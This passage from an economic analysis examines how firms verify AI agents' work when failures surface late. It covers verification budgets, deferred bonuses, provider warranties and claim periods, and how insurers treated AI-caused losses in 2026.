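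As computing gets cheaper, agents can take on more tasks, including many that nobody can afford to verify. A company sets its verification budget to minimise the sum of what it spends on checks and what it pays for unchecked bad work. If it pays nothing for bad work, it does best by spending as little as possible on checks. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that other companies can use, but a company has no reason to count those benefits in its budget. Catalini and colleagues conclude that companies will rationally release unverified work that looks valuable until the feedback arrives.

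The conclusion about incentives holds whenever somebody else pays for the failure. The verification formula is more doubtful. In Catalini and colleagues' formula, a longer delay makes verification less affordable, whereas in the running example a review costs $25 whether a failure would surface in one week or 20, and the longer delay makes it more valuable. The difference depends on whether anyone can recognise a mistake early. An employee can compare a price list with a supplier's invoice in minutes, even if the error would otherwise take months to surface. A six-month forecast may have nothing to be compared with yet, so verifying it means waiting or accepting responsibility for the outcome.

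Other conclusions follow closely from the model's assumptions. In the model, the cost of automation falls towards zero as computing grows, so agents can eventually do every task. Verification, however, depends on human experience, which people gain by doing the work that agents take over. Using AI to verify AI makes matters worse because the model assumes a large penalty for shared errors. The core model also fixes wages and verification budgets, although in practice many expensive failures would probably raise the budgets.

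The core model is also uncalibrated. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how fast the gap between automation and verification is growing or how much unverified work companies release, and their curves are illustrations. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that the paper cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. That fall is consistent with fewer people learning to verify, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to do so. Catalini also points to the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices. The crash is an example of hidden risk in automated systems, but it isn't evidence about how often AI agents create such risk.

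### Making pay depend on later outcomes

An employer can hold back part of a bonus until most failures have had time to surface. If delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of six weeks, 90% of failures surface within 14 weeks. With an average of 26 weeks, the employer would have to wait 60 weeks. Paying the withheld part even to people who have left, minus deductions for failures found since, removes the advantage of leaving early. But the amount at stake still has to be large when errors are rare, which is the problem Bastani and Cachon found.

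Late failures are also hard to attribute, because several people and agents may have edited the file by the time somebody finds a wrong figure. Worse, someone who stands to lose a bonus has a reason not to report a mistake, so a penalty meant to make people care about the delay could lengthen it. An employer can reduce this risk by not deducting anything for mistakes that people report themselves.

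An employer who rewards checking instead of the outcome doesn't have to wait for the outcome to be known. In Huang and colleagues' model, paying for visible checking effort leads more workers to check delegated work and narrows the range of conditions in which AI makes the employer worse off. But effort is hard to observe, since a log can show that a reviewer had a file open for ten minutes but not that the reviewer read it.

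### Warranties and time limits

A company that buys an agent's work from a provider can ask for a warranty, under which the provider pays for failures. How much this protects the company depends mostly on the warranty's time limit. The table uses the running example's failure costs and exponentially distributed delays, and assumes the provider repays the full cost of any failure reported within that limit.

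| Claim period, from delivery | Six-week average delay | 26-week average delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 weeks | 89% of failures, 66% of losses | 39% of failures, 10% of losses |
| 52 weeks | Nearly all failures and losses | 86% of failures, 60% of losses |

A warranty always covers a smaller share of losses than of failures, because the failures that surface after it expires are the most expensive. If failures take 26 weeks on average to surface, a provider offering a 13-week warranty would pay for only a tenth of the damage, and so would have little reason to prevent slow-surfacing failures. The provider might even prefer late-surfacing failures to early ones.

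If the claim period starts at discovery, the buyer has, say, 13 weeks to make a claim after learning of the failure, however old the work is. In principle, this fully covers failures discovered late. But the provider takes on a liability with no end date, and by the time of the claim it may have gone out of business or deleted its records. A final cutoff, such as five years after delivery, limits this liability but again leaves the buyer to bear the cost of the failures that take longest to discover. The parties may also disagree about when the buyer should have noticed the failure.

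A full warranty removes the buyer's reason to check. If the provider repays every loss, the buyer saves nothing by paying for the $25 review. The contract therefore has to leave some of the loss with the buyer or require specific checks, such as reconciling refunds every night.

Providers can also hide how much effort they put into a service, for instance by using a cheaper model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) studies how to pay such providers under open-ended arrangements such as monthly subscriptions. The best contracts use a running statistical score that compares how likely the observed results would be under different levels of effort. This score would count a silent failure as a success until somebody found it, so the contract would reward cutting corners where feedback is slow. Checking a random sample of the work would provide earlier evidence.

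### What insurance covered in 2026

Insurance can pay for failures that a provider or a small company couldn't afford. Until recently, many policies didn't mention AI, and buyers assumed that ordinary cyber or professional cover would apply. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reported in August that insurers were rapidly adding broad AI exclusions when customers renewed. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how the changes differ between types of policy:

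| Type of policy | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Commercial general liability | A standard exclusion, introduced in January, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| Cyber | The most stable cover, mainly for data breaches and attacks, but not designed for harm from an AI system's output |
| Technology errors and omissions | Some insurers refuse to cover AI output, while others cover a specific list of AI risks |
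| Directors' and officers' liability, employment practices | Several insurers exclude claims arising from any use of AI |

The January exclusion comes from the industry body that writes standard policy forms, and insurers can adopt it, but other restrictions are less visible. Fenwick warns that an insurer may narrow a definition or revise a base form without labelling the change an AI exclusion, and the customer may find out only when making a claim. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* notes that early exclusions often use the words "arising out of", which can exclude claims only remotely connected to AI.

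For a silent failure, the technology errors and omissions policy probably matters most, because it covers customers' claims about faulty services. A customer who never received a refund might have such a claim. If an agent's mistake leads a company to underprice its own product, no outsider has a claim, so a liability policy wouldn't normally pay. Cyber cover may not help either. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* advises companies to ask whether their policy applies when their own AI causes a loss without an attacker. It describes AI wording as "in year two" and still untested, whereas it took a decade of claims to settle what early cyber policies meant.

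Late discovery can also leave a mistake uninsured. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, even if the mistake happened earlier. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2026, the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the 2027 renewal, and a customer discovers the mistake in 2028. The 2028 policy would exclude the claim, and the 2026 policy would have expired. A company that delegates work whose mistakes surface late therefore needs to know both whether its current policy covers AI and whether it can still report old mistakes after a renewal.

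Specialist AI insurance exists but is new. Insure Your Agent's *Operator Edition* lists policies from AIUC, which began writing AI cover in the United States in 2025, and from Munich Re, which has insured AI performance since 2018. It also lists Armilla, which offers up to $25 million per company for risks including performance errors and hallucinations. Fenwick describes standalone AI products as early-stage and not yet widely adopted. Some large companies instead consider a captive, an insurance company they own, to cover gaps between their other policies. A captive spreads the cost over time but leaves the loss with the same owner.

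An insurer also needs to know how often agents fail and how much late discovery costs, and few companies can supply good figures. In the running example, the expected loss is $81 a task, but an insurer that relied on the company's four-week-old incident log would estimate only about $6. A premium near that figure would look profitable until the older failures surfaced. An insurer that recognised the uncertainty might charge much more than $81 or refuse to offer cover.

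Insurance can weaken the incentive to check in the same way as a warranty. With full cover, the company saves nothing directly from its $25 review, so reviewing is worthwhile only if it lowers the premium by more than $25 a task. At a six-week delay, the insurer could afford a reduction of up to $50. But it would first need evidence, such as results from tests with planted errors, that the reviews take place and find real failures.
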